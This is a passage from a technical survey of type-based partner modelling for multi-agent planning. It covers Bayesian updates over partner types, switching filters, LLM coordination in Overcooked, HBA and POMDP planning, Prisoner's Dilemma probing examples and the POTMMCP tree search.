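Schwartz and colleagues measured how much probability the approximate belief assigned to the other agents' true policies. In every environment, the average rose over the episode, and it improved roughly steadily with more planning time, which also meant more particles. Accuracy dropped in unusually long episodes, beyond about step 37 in the two-agent predator-prey task. They suggest that such episodes reach states that agents rarely encounter. They also expect that more candidate policies will require more particles, though the increase should be smaller if many of the policies behave alike, because confusing two similar types does little harm to planning.

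Other filters give each particle a weight. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) uses such a filter for teams whose members come and go. Each particle includes a guess about which teammates exist. At every step the program resamples particles in proportion to their weights, predicts the teammates' actions, the new state and the teammates' types, and then reweights the particles. The types are vectors that a neural network revises at each step, so the method gives up the fixed list of candidates but can represent agents that nobody listed.

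### Partners that change type

All of this assumes a pure type distribution, in which the other agent keeps one type for the whole interaction. Under a mixed distribution, where the type can change, the product rule can eliminate every candidate type, as it does for the partner who tosses a coin to choose between "always A" and "always B".

Adding noise to the types prevents the collapse, but the agent can still become almost certain of a wrong type. For example, one type might play A with probability 0.95 and the other B with probability 0.95, while the opponent actually chooses by tossing a fair coin. Starting from even odds, each A multiplies the odds on the first type by 19 and each B divides them by 19, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. After 100 tosses a difference of about ten is typical, which makes the odds $19^{10}$, or about six trillion to one,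 in favour of one type. The agent then predicts that type's favourite action with probability 0.95, when the true probability is 0.5.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had proposed adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, analyse this sum posterior, which replaces the likelihood with

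$$L(h_t \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \theta(a_k \mid h_k).$$

A type that gives zero probability to an action now adds nothing to its sum for that round. With deterministic types, each type's sum is the number of rounds it predicted correctly. In the coin-toss example, each type is right about half the time, so from a uniform prior the belief tends to the correct value of one half for each type.

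The sum rule fails in a much simpler situation. Suppose one type always plays A, the other chooses A or B with equal probability, and the partner is the first type throughout. After $t$ rounds the product rule scores the types 1 and $0.5^t$, so from an even prior the true type has a probability of 0.999 after ten rounds. The sum rule scores them $t$ and $t/2$. However many rounds are played, the true type's probability stays at 2/3 and the forecast probability of A stays at 5/6, even though the partner always plays A. The random type gains half a point each round, and the rule never penalises it for the probability it wrongly gave to B.

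Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution of types, pure or mixed, if average overlap and average stochasticity both tend to zero. Average overlap measures how often different types could have produced the same action. Each round's overlap is the mean probability that all the types gave the observed action, or zero if fewer than two types gave it positive probability, and these values are then averaged over rounds. Average stochasticity measures how random the types are, from 0 for deterministic types to 1 for types that choose uniformly among all actions. In the example where the sum rule fails, the overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5.

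These conditions are hard to meet. Albrecht and colleagues argue that randomness often fades in practice because learning agents explore less over time, and they illustrate convergence with three such learners as types. People, however, keep making random choices. Albrecht and colleagues also advise choosing types with little overlap, because similar types waste computation. But a designer still needs both tit-for-tat and grim trigger to predict the consequences of a defection, even though the two overlap completely while everyone cooperates.

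### Where the prior enters

The theorem also needs a condition that Albrecht and colleagues don't state. Let $f(\theta)$ be the true frequency with which chance draws type $\theta$. If the types never overlap and never randomise, then in the long run the sum for type $\theta$ grows by $f(\theta)$ per round. The prior still multiplies this sum, so the belief tends to

$$\frac{P(\theta)\,f(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,f(\theta')}.$$

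This equals $f(\theta)$ if the prior is uniform. It also equals $f(\theta)$ for any positive prior if the partner has one fixed type, since only one term is then non-zero. If the partner changes type, a non-uniform prior continues to affect the belief however long the agent observes. For example, if the true frequencies are 50/50 and the prior is 80/20, the belief tends to 80/20. The last step of the published proof sets the denominator to 1 on the grounds that the true frequencies sum to 1, but this leaves out the priors that multiply them. The worked examples all use uniform priors, so they don't reveal the omission.

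*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps a count for each opponent model and adds one whenever that model predicted the observed action. In the experiments, the counts stay the same if no model predicted it. The prior sets the starting counts, so it is added to the evidence rather than multiplied by it. With starting counts of 8 and 2 and a partner that splits its time equally between the two types, the first type's share after 1,000 rounds is about 508/1,010, or 50.3%.

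To solve the overlap problem, which remains under counting, the agent has to treat the frequencies of the types as unknown. In the 2/3 example, let $x$ be the share of rounds in which the partner is the type that always plays A. The probability of an A in any round is then $x + (1-x)/2$. If every value of $x$ is equally likely at the start, the expected value of $x$ after 100 A's in a row is 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the run continues. This is ordinary Bayesian inference about a mixture, and it lowers the estimated share of the random type because that type plays A only half the time. It takes more computation than the sum rule because each action may have come from any of several types, so the number of possible explanations multiplies with each action. Larger problems therefore need approximations.

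Types can also change together. Suppose two agents each play "always A" or "always B", redrawn in every round so that exactly one of them has each type. Seen separately, each agent plays A half the time, and two independent sum posteriors give probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations. Two of those never happen. Albrecht and colleagues' correlated posterior scores whole combinations instead:

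$$P(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_m \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_m)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j(a_{j,k} \mid h_k),$$

where $m$ is the number of other agents and $a_{j,k}$ is agent $j$'s action in round $k$. In the example, with a uniform prior, the two combinations that do occur get one half each and the others get zero. Convergence requires the same vanishing overlap and stochasticity, and the same caution about the prior applies. Like any correlated belief, it needs a number for every combination of types, but the program can compute each individual action probability once and reuse it across combinations.

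### Types that persist for a while

Real partners seldom draw a new type at random every round. If a partner follows type A for fifty rounds and then type B for fifty, the sum rule gives the two types equal weight, although the next action will very probably come from B. To track such a partner, the agent needs a belief about the current type and a model of how types change.

A switching filter supplies this with one extra step. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that the partner changes between rounds, and $q$ the distribution from which it draws a new type. Before each observation the agent computes

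$$\tilde b_t(\theta) = (1-\kappa)\,b_t(\theta) + \kappa\,q(\theta),$$

and then multiplies $\tilde b_t(\theta)$ by $\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ and rescales as usual. With $\kappa = 0$ this is the product rule. With $\kappa = 1$ the past tells the agent nothing about which type comes next. In between, every type that $q$ allows gets back a little probability each round, so none stays at zero for good. For the partner who changes from A to B, with $\kappa = 0.05$ and $q$ uniform, the first B is enough to raise the forecast of another B to 97.5%.

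The filter also keeps the belief from becoming too extreme to change quickly. With the earlier partners, who cooperate 90% and 60% of the time, the product rule gives odds of nearly seven billion to one in favour of the first type after 100 typical rounds with it. If the partner then switches to the second type, the odds take about 73 typical rounds to return to even. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the belief in the first type cannot exceed about 0.95, even after endless cooperation, and it returns to even in fewer than ten typical rounds after the switch. The drawback is that the agent stays somewhat unsure of a partner that never changes, so choosing $\kappa$, like choosing the prior, requires a judgement about partners.

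Several systems use rougher versions of the same idea. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), which is meant for opponents that are themselves learning, applies Bayes' rule to recent actions and averages the results, giving older ones less weight. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses four opponent types (aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic) and multiplies the belief by the likelihood of a whole match only after the match ends. Each update therefore uses plenty of evidence, but the opponent can change style during a match without the belief changing until the match is over.

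### BayesBeliefAgent

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) applies belief updating to an agent that plans with a large language model. The agent, BayesBeliefAgent, cooks burritos with an unfamiliar partner in a variant of the video game Overcooked. The hidden variable is the partner's current skill, such as chopping or washing plates. A small program separate from the language model maintains a belief about this skill.

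The program uses the product rule over a stretch of at most ten steps, beginning when the partner last completed a skill. When the partner completes another skill, the program adds one to that skill's count. It then resets each skill's probability to the skill's count plus one, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With four skills, if the partner has chopped three times and washed once, the program starts the next stretch with probabilities of 4/8 for chopping, 2/8 for washing and 1/8 for each of the others.

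This does less than a full switching filter. The reset records how often the partner has used each skill but not the order, so it can't represent the tendency for potting to follow chopping. It also assumes that the skill stays fixed within a stretch, so only the likelihoods can indicate that a partner has dropped a task halfway.

The likelihoods are approximate too. The agent has no information about how its partner turns a skill into movements, so it computes how probable each movement would be if its own controller were carrying out that skill. Passing an object or putting it down is consistent with several skills, so the program tempers the likelihoods of those actions with a weight of 0.35.

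The program also uses the belief to decide when to interrupt the agent's own plan. If the partner's recent actions have a combined probability below 0.04 under the most likely skill, and that skill has been a stable and confident guess, the agent stops and asks the language model for a new plan. The problem with a fixed threshold is that the combined probability shrinks as more actions are included. Ten actions with probability 0.7 each give 0.028, though none of them is surprising. Comparing types avoids this problem because every type's product covers the same actions.

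In the most open of three kitchen layouts, BayesBeliefAgent identified the partner's skill correctly 79% of the time. ProAgent, a language-model planner with no such belief update, managed 78%. When it identified the skill correctly, ProAgent still chose or continued an unhelpful skill of its own 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. In the same layout, with partners specialising in plating and washing, the language model averaged 1,190 points with the belief alone, 1,405 with interruptions alone and 1,533 with both. The standard deviations were above 400, so the ranking is suggestive at best. Systems trained by reinforcement learning in the game still beat all the language-model agents in most settings. One of them, TALENTS, uses a "fixed-share" update, which returns a small share of weight to every candidate after each step, much as a switching filter does.

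### When nobody can compute the likelihood

Sometimes a designer can describe how partners differ but can't say how probable each action is. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, study a robot whose partner may be unable to do some things, such as lift objects in the bedroom. A type lists which capabilities the partner has and lacks, so 20 capabilities give over a million types. Predicting a type's behaviour requires solving a planning problem for the robot and its partner.

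The CE-CM method uses approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces the likelihood with simulation. After each task, the program draws 500 capability lists from the prior. It plans the task as if each list were true, and keeps the lists whose simulated events are close enough to what really happened. The kept lists approximate the posterior, and the program marks a capability as present if more than half of them include it. As in particle filtering, candidates that explain the observations better are more likely to be kept, but here the match only has to be approximate.

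CE-CM pools the lists kept after every task, so a list's weight is its prior times the number of tasks it explained. This is the sum rule again, applied to tasks instead of actions. Strict Bayesian updating would require a list to explain all the tasks. Suppose four tasks reveal nothing about a capability and a fifth proves that it is missing, with equal numbers of lists kept each time. In the household experiments the prior gave each capability an 80% chance of being present, so the pooled share would be (4 × 0.8 + 0)/5 = 64%, and the program would still conclude that the partner has it. Pooling also helps if the partner's capabilities change, because no list is permanently ruled out.

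The method still worked well in a simulated household with fixed preferences over plans, where its estimates were almost free of error after five tasks. In Overcooked, with ten capabilities and simulated partners, 18% to 20% of the estimated capabilities were still wrong after five tasks. Knowing the partner's capabilities also did little to help predict its actions, because many plans were equally good.

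Human players were harder still. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people, and CE-CM usually kept fewer than ten of its 500 lists per task, because people rarely followed the one plan it had simulated for each list. A variant called CE-CM-Div simulates up to 50 plans per list and keeps the list if any of them is close to what the person did. Each person played under three sets of restrictions, for which the variant cut the error from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39% and from 46% to 27%.

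Those figures look less impressive beside a trivial guess. The first and third sets of restrictions each removed three of the ten capabilities (in the first set, those for handling vegetables), so assuming that the player could do everything would have given a 30% error rate in both cases. The acceptance rule may be part of the reason. A fully capable partner could do anything a limited one does, so with enough simulated plans, at least one plan generated from the full list of capabilities would always match the observed behaviour. A true likelihood would depend on how many of the plans match, so if a partner never chopped the onions in any game, it would lower the probability that they were able to.

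## Choosing actions against a belief

To choose an action given its belief, the planning agent can treat the other agents as part of an environment with some hidden variables, because their rules are fixed. This turns the game into a single-agent planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### From a game to a one-agent problem

In a POMDP, the current hidden state and the agent's action must determine the probabilities of the next hidden state, the next observation and the reward. When other agents are present, the state of the environment and the agent's action usually don't determine these probabilities. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the environment never changes, but a partner playing grim trigger cooperates or defects depending on whether the planning agent has ever defected. The planning agent also may not know that its partner plays grim trigger.

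Schwartz and colleagues put the missing information into the hidden state. It becomes the same triple that their belief covers: the environment state $s$, the other agents' private histories $g$ and their joint type $\theta$. Before the first move, chance draws the state from its starting distribution and the joint type from the prior, and the private histories are empty. In each round the planning agent takes an action $a$, and the others take actions $a'$ with probability $\theta(a' \mid g)$. The environment then produces a new state $s'$, an observation $o$ for the planning agent and observations $o'$ for the others. The probability of reaching the hidden state $(s', g a' o', \theta)$ and observing $o$ is therefore

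$$\theta(a' \mid g)\;G(s', o, o' \mid s, a, a'),$$

where $G$ again stands for the environment's rules. All other transitions have probability zero, because types never change and a history can only grow by one step at a time. If $r(s,a,a')$ is the planning agent's payoff, its expected reward in this hidden state is $\sum_{a'} \theta(a' \mid g)\, r(s,a,a')$. Both quantities depend only on the current triple and the planning agent's action, as a POMDP requires.

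Schwartz and colleagues prove that every policy the planning agent could follow has the same expected return in the POMDP as in the original game. The proof works backwards from the last round, where the expected payoff is the same in both problems because it averages the same payoffs over the same belief. If the values from round $t+1$ on are equal in both problems, the values from round $t$ on are also equal, because the POMDP's probabilities are products of the game's probabilities. If the game has no last round, discounting keeps the error small when the calculation stops after enough rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 rounds is worth at most 0.26.

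The proof needs each $\theta$ to stay the same whichever policy the planning agent adopts, which rules out partners that read its code.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The planning agent can't see the triple, but its belief $b$ contains everything in its history that matters for future payoffs. It can therefore plan as if the belief itself were the state. Let $R(b,a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ under belief $b$, and $P(o \mid b,a)$ the probability that observation $o$ follows. Let $b_{a,o}$ be the belief after updating on both. The best achievable expected return satisfies the Bellman equation

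$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\, R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\; V(b_{a,o}) \Big].$$

A policy that always picks a maximising action is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return averaged over the prior. Information affects the value through $b_{a,o}$ rather than through a separate exploration bonus. An action that distinguishes the types leads to beliefs under which the agent can choose better later.

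A fixed plan has some expected return against each type, so its average return is linear in the belief. At each belief, $V$ is the highest average return of any plan, which makes it convex. The average of $V$ over the beliefs that an observation could produce is therefore at least $V$ at the current belief, so free information never lowers the expected return.

Finding the highest line is hard because there are so many plans. Each plan specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two actions and two observations, a five-round plan contains 31 decisions, so there are $2^{31}$, or about two billion, such plans. In Zhu and Lin's experiments, a standard POMDP solver took about two hours on a route-planning problem with two agents on a 3 × 3 grid. Solving the problem exactly on an 8 × 8 grid was infeasible.

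### The HBA rule

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, is this calculation for the case where everyone sees all states and actions, so that only the types are hidden. For a history $h$ ending in state $s$, the value of an action $a$ is

$$E(a \mid h) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h) \sum_{a'} \theta(a' \mid h)\; Q(h, a, a'),$$

$$Q(h, a, a') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a')\,\Big[\, r(s,a,a') + \gamma \max_{\hat a} E(\hat a \mid h') \Big].$$

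$T$ gives the probability of the next state, and $h'$ is $h$ with the joint action and the new state added. The first line averages over types and their possible actions, and the second adds the immediate payoff to the best value obtainable afterwards. The agent takes an action with the highest $E$ and breaks ties at random.

Each evaluation of $E$ requires more evaluations one step deeper, so the program expands a tree of possible futures. If two agents have five actions each and the environment adds no randomness, a ten-step tree has $25^{10}$ endings, or about 95 trillion. Albrecht and colleagues recommend a depth limit or, in complex tasks, planners that sample a small part of the tree.

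The formulas above follow their later version of HBA, which weights each type by $P(\theta \mid h)$, where $h$ is the imagined history the calculation has reached. They argue that this version needs no deliberate exploration because it already predicts how each action will change its beliefs. They add that explicit exploration may still be worthwhile for planners with a limited depth and for agents that learn new types as they act.

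### Planning with a frozen belief

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original rule differs in one symbol. It computes the weights from the real history $h_t$ and keeps them at $P(\theta \mid h_t)$ throughout the tree. The types still react to imagined moves, but the agent updates its belief about them only after it makes a real move and observes the result. It then plans again. Zhu and Lin describe the same shortcut for types that depend only on the current state. With the belief fixed, the problem has no hidden information, so standard methods solve it quickly.

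Planning with a frozen belief amounts to assuming that the other agent will draw a new type in every future round, with probabilities given by the current belief. The resulting values are correct if the agent does switch types this way with known frequencies, but they can be badly wrong if it keeps one type.

Suppose a robot can take a job worth 6 that is available only now, or wait at a locked door with something worth 10 behind it. Its partner either opens the door in every round or never opens it, and the robot gives each type probability one half. Waiting is worth 5, because a partner that doesn't open the door now never will. But a frozen-belief planner assumes the door has a 50% chance of opening in each round, even after it has stayed shut. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner values waiting at 5 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 9.1 and turns the job down.

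QMDP, another shortcut, has a different flaw. It computes the value each action would have if the planning agent knew the partner's type, then averages these values under the current belief. This assumes that the type will become known right after the next move, so QMDP gives no extra value to actions that would reveal it.

In Zhu and Lin's 3 × 3 example, the exact planner reached its goal in five steps, QMDP in six and the frozen-belief planners in seven. The difference was much smaller in their test on an 8 × 8 map, where the other vehicle was usually heading for some goal. A planner that froze its belief while planning but updated it after every real move averaged 4.76 steps, with each collision counted as the longest allowed route. Ignoring the other vehicle, the shortest paths averaged 4.16 steps, so no planner could have beaten this one by more than 0.6 of a step on average. A planner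 that never updated its initial belief averaged 6.62 steps.

These routes are a favourable case for freezing, because a vehicle driving towards its goal reveals information whatever the planning agent does. Zhu and Lin use the term "probing action" for a move that gains information without sacrificing future return. In their example, the planning agent moves one cell down, which is on its shortest path anyway. Meanwhile, the other vehicle's move shows that its goal must lie further down the map, so the planning agent turns left to avoid that vehicle. A planner has to anticipate such information to make good use of it, but doesn't have to sacrifice return to get it. With partners who react to the planning agent, learning about them may require actions that lower its return.

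### What the calculation guarantees

The case for acting on the Bellman equation is an argument with five premises.

1. Each other agent follows a fixed rule, which may depend on its whole history but does not change with the planning agent's choice of policy.
2. Chance draws the true joint policy from the prior.
3. The planning agent knows the game: how states change, who observes what, and what it will be paid.
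4. It updates its belief exactly.
5. It solves the resulting POMDP exactly.

It follows that the planning agent's policy maximises $\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)$, the expected return averaged over the prior, where $U(\pi, \theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ against joint type $\theta$. The first three premises ensure that the POMDP describes the real situation, and the last two ensure that the agent solves it correctly.

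The second premise, the most demanding, requires the partner's true policy to be on the list and the prior to match how often each type of partner occurs. A designer who doesn't know these frequencies can still treat the prior as a statement of opinion. The argument then shows only that the agent's policy is best given the designer's beliefs, and an observer with a different prior could reasonably expect it to do poorly.

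The third premise is easier to relax. If the agent is also unsure of the payoffs and transitions, as in the work of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, it treats them as hidden variables too. This makes the problem larger but doesn't change its form.

Even if all five premises hold, the agent may do badly against the partner it actually meets. Being best on average is compatible with a large loss against an unlikely type. Suppose $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal, $\pi_\theta$ is the best response to type $\theta$, and $D$ is the largest possible difference between two returns in the game. Since $\pi$ has at least as high an average as $\pi_\theta$, whatever it loses against $\theta$ it must make up against the other types. This gives

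$$U(\pi_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1-P(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\, D.$$

For a type with prior probability 0.9, the loss is at most $D/9$. Below a prior probability of one half, the bound exceeds $D$, so it does not constrain the loss.

### Provoking a partner to find out who it is

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how an agent can use this calculation to decide whether to test its partner. The payoffs are the same as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), but the discount factor is now 0.9. The planning agent assigns probability $p$ to its partner being one that always cooperates and $1-p$ to its partner being one that plays grim trigger.

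Cooperating forever earns 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 against either type. If the agent defects once, it should keep defecting, since an unconditional cooperator will still cooperate and grim trigger never will again. Constant defection earns 50 against the cooperator. Against grim trigger it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14. The expected return from defecting is 50$p$ + 14(1 − $p$) = 14 + 36$p$, which exceeds 30 only if $p$ is above 4/9.

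At $p$ = 0.5 the Bayes-optimal agent therefore defects and expects to earn 32. If the partner plays grim trigger, the agent earns 14 when it could have earned 30. Its reasoning was still sound, and no policy would do better on average over many partners drawn with these odds.

Tit-for-tat, unlike grim trigger, forgives a defection as soon as the agent cooperates again. If it replaces grim trigger as a possible type, the agent can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second and watch what its partner does in the second. If the partner cooperates, it is the unconditional cooperator, and the agent can defect from then on. If the partner defects, it is playing tit-for-tat, and the agent goes back to cooperating for good. This plan earns 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 against tit-for-tat and 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2 against the unconditional cooperator.

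| Plan | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for ever | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect once, cooperate once, then adapt | 48.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 + 18.9$p$ |
| Defect twice, then adapt | 50 | 27.8 | 27.8 + 22.2$p$ |

The single defection beats steady cooperation once $p$ exceeds 0.7/18.9, or about 0.037. Above roughly 0.46, defecting twice is better still, because the partner is so likely to be exploitable that cooperating in the second round is wasteful. The three averages are the straight lines described earlier, and $V$ is the highest of them at each $p$.

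If testing is worthwhile at all, the agent should do it immediately. Both types cooperate as long as the agent does, so a round of cooperation does not change the belief, and the agent faces the same choice again after losing one round of possible exploitation. For the same reason, an agent that starts below the threshold cooperates forever and never learns which type it faces, even though its predictions are always correct.

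This case undermines Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's claim that HBA achieves optimal efficiency if the candidate set contains the true types and each of these always learns the same thing from the same history. Both "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat fit that description. But an HBA agent that starts with $p$ = 0.02 earns 3 per round from an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 5. They assume that the agent will eventually know the types, which correct predictions alone don't ensure.

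Patience affects the two tests differently. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold for testing against tit-for-tat falls to about 0.005, because the agent takes the loss from testing only once and can exploit a cooperator for much longer. Against grim trigger, the threshold rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.49, because the punishment lasts longer as well as the gains.

### The value of information

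Chalkiadakis and Boutilier split the value of an action into its estimated value under the agent's current beliefs and the value of the information it provides, which they describe informally as that information's ability to change future decisions. In a game with other agents, the estimated value has to include how the action will influence their later behaviour, and the information includes what the action reveals about their strategies.

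The tit-for-tat example separates into these parts. Suppose $p$ = 0.2 and the agent defects once, then always cooperates, whatever its partner does. It expects 29.3 + 2.7$p$ = 29.84, which is 0.16 less than if it had never defected. Acting on the partner's response adds 0.2 × 0.81 × 20 = 3.24, because the agent has a one in five chance of finding a cooperator and gaining 20, discounted by two rounds. Testing therefore has an expected value of 33.08, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

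Against grim trigger, the first defection is just as revealing, because the partner's next move identifies its type for certain. But this information has no value, because once the agent has defected, its best course is to keep defecting against either type. It should therefore defect only if it expects to gain from the exploitation itself.

Both shortcuts get the tit-for-tat case wrong at $p$ = 0.2. The frozen-belief planner counts the payoff lost by testing but not the value of adapting afterwards, so it values a defection at 29.84 and cooperates. It tests its partner only if $p$ exceeds 0.26, seven times the correct threshold. QMDP has the same threshold for the opposite reason. It values cooperation at 0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 30 = 33.6, because it assumes it will know the partner's type by the next round and can start exploiting a cooperator then. But it learns nothing about the type by cooperating,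 so it repeats the same calculation every round and keeps cooperating.

Zhu and Lin suggest updating the belief for the first few levels of the tree and then freezing it, as a compromise between exact planning and freezing it from the start. Each updated level multiplies any error in the later values by at most the discount factor, so with a discount factor of 0.9, ten levels reduce the error to at most about 35% of its original size. Two levels are enough for the tit-for-tat test, because the partner's response arrives in the second round. The planner will still ignore any response that arrives deeper in the tree than the updated levels.

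Simply cutting the tree off also makes information look less valuable. An agent that counted just the next ten rounds would test its partner only if $p$ exceeded about 0.063, because it would ignore most of the rounds in which it could exploit a cooperator.

### Exploration that can't be undone

Many learning programs explore by acting at random some of the time. Suppose an agent facing grim trigger normally cooperates but defects with probability 0.1 in each round, and keeps defecting once it has set off the punishment. Its expected return is 21.6 instead of 30, and it has an 88% chance of provoking its partner within 20 rounds. If the partner might be an unconditional cooperator, this policy's average return always lies between those of defecting at once and never defecting, so it is never better than the better of those two.

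Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that exploration could significantly improve an agent that learned models of its rivals in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They presented their lookahead method in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), and in 1999 they stressed that an exploratory action may improve the agent's model of its opponent but leave the agent in a much worse position. Looking ahead under several possible models helps the agent identify such actions, because an action that is harmless under the most likely model may be disastrous under another.

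Adding grim trigger as a third type in the Prisoner's Dilemma can make testing the partner a bad choice. The probability of "always cooperate" stays at 0.2, and tit-for-tat and grim trigger share the remaining 0.8. As before, the agent tests its partner by defecting once and then cooperating. If the partner retaliates, the agent cooperates for one more round to see whether the partner forgives it. Grim trigger never forgives, so the test earns only 12.3 against it. The test's expected payoff is 33.08 when grim trigger has zero probability, and it falls by 0.17 for each percentage point moved from tit-for-tat to grim trigger. When grim trigger's probability reaches about 18%, the test loses its advantage over steady cooperation, and the agent should not test its partner, even though tit-for-tat is still by far the most likely type.

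## Planning by sampling, and how well it performs

An exact solution gives the best action for every belief the planning agent might hold, and the computation grows with each extra agent and each extra step. Zhu and Lin's exact solver needed two hours for a problem with nine squares and two agents. In their largest test, 50 agents have five moves each, which makes about 9 × 10³⁴ joint moves in a single step, too many for any program to list. Planners for larger problems instead estimate values from random simulations. They plan only from the current belief and plan again after each real move.

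The accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, so a huge state space doesn't by itself make the estimate less accurate. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the average of 10,000 independent simulations of one fixed plan has a standard error of at most 0.01, whether the game has a thousand states or 10¹⁴. Finding a plan worth simulating is harder than estimating its value.

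### Simulating from the belief

Monte-Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures out of simulated games. Each node stands for a history that the planning agent could see. It records how often the search has tried each action there and the average return that followed. When the other agents' types are hidden, one simulation runs like this:

1. Draw a state, a private history for each other agent and a joint type from the current belief.
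2. Move down the tree. At each node, choose the planning agent's action by a rule that favours high averages and rarely tried actions, draw the others' actions from the sampled type, and simulate the environment's response.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it and estimate the return from there on.
4. Pass the discounted return back up, updating the record of every action on the path.

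When time runs out, the agent takes the action it tried most often at the top of the search tree. Albrecht and Stone credit the idea to Barrett and colleagues, whose 2011 work on the pursuit task modified UCT, a standard tree search, to sample a type for each other agent in every simulation.

The sampled type stays the same throughout a simulation, which lets the search account for future learning. Suppose the planning agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives probability 0.2 to a partner that always cooperates and 0.8 to tit-for-tat. Of 1,000 simulations that begin with a defection, about 200 contain the unconditional cooperator, which cooperates in the next round, and about 800 contain tit-for-tat, which retaliates. These responses lead to different nodes, and continued defection earns a higher return at the first, while returning to cooperation earns a higher return at the second.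 The mix of types at each node approximates the updated belief, although the program never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. The average returns at the root therefore include the benefit of testing the partner.

A search that redraws the opponent's type at every step doesn't account for the value of what the opponent's moves reveal, because redrawing amounts to planning with a frozen belief. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) describes such a search for a game in which one spacecraft pursues another. At every step in the tree, the search draws a new policy for the opponent, choosing with equal probability from two policies when it plans for the pursuer and three when it plans for the evader.

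### How POTMMCP guides the search

Plain tree search uses many of its simulations on poor actions. In one of the pursuit games that Schwartz and colleagues tested, the planning agent has four actions and 64 possible observations, so there are 256 continuations after one step and more than 65,000 after two. Their planner, POTMMCP (Partially Observable Type-based Meta Monte-Carlo Planning), uses the candidate policies to predict what the other agents will do, and narrows the search by also using them to suggest actions for the planning agent.

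Before the game, the program pairs every policy available to the planning agent with every joint policy on the list. It simulates 1,000 episodes per pairing and records the planning agent's average return. With five policies on each side, that takes 25,000 episodes, each lasting under a second. If a designer later adds a policy, the program needs to simulate only the new pairings.

Let $U(\pi,\theta)$ be the table's entry for the planning agent's policy $\pi$ against joint type $\theta$. The meta-policy converts these payoffs into probabilities with a softmax function:

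$$\sigma(\pi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(U(\pi,\theta)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\pi'}\exp\big(U(\pi',\theta)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the meta-policy favours the highest payoff. Near zero, the meta-policy always picks the policy with the highest payoff, and at very high temperatures it picks evenly among them. The main experiments used 0.25. At that temperature, three policies that earn 1, 0.5 and 0 against some type receive probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Schwartz and colleagues keep some weight on the lower-scoring policies because the payoffs in the table are for whole episodes from the start, and a different policy may be best once the belief has changed. A suitable temperature depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling all three payoffs in this example would raise the top policy's probability to 98%.

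Inside the tree, the program chooses actions with a rule called PUCT. At history $h$ it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\left[(1-\lambda)\,P(a \mid h) + \frac{\lambda}{|A|}\right]\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Here $Q(h,a)$ is the average return so far, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search tried action $a$ there. $P(a \mid h)$ is the search prior, the probability of the action under the suggested policies. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $\lambda$ mixes in an equal share for each of the $|A|$ actions.

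The experiments used $c = 1.25$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with average returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a node has five actions and the search has visited it 100 times, 90 of them choosing the action to which the search prior gives probability 1. That action's bonus has fallen to 0.08. An untried action with a search prior of zero has a bonus of 1.25, so the search will try it next even if the other action has the maximum average return of 1.

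The search prior itself improves during the search. A new node contains a single sampled type, which may be an unlikely one. Suppose the true belief at that node is 80% that another driver will yield, and the suggested policies are to go if the driver yields and to wait otherwise. If the first simulation to arrive happens to contain the stubborn driver, the search prior puts everything on waiting. Earlier planners that used PUCT computed the search prior once, when they added the node. POTMMCP averages in a new suggestion at every visit, so that in the long run

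$$P(a \mid h) \to \sum_\theta b(\theta \mid h)\sum_\pi \sigma(\pi \mid \theta)\,\pi(a \mid h),$$

where $b(\theta \mid h)$ is the belief at that node. In the example, the search prior for going rises towards 80%.

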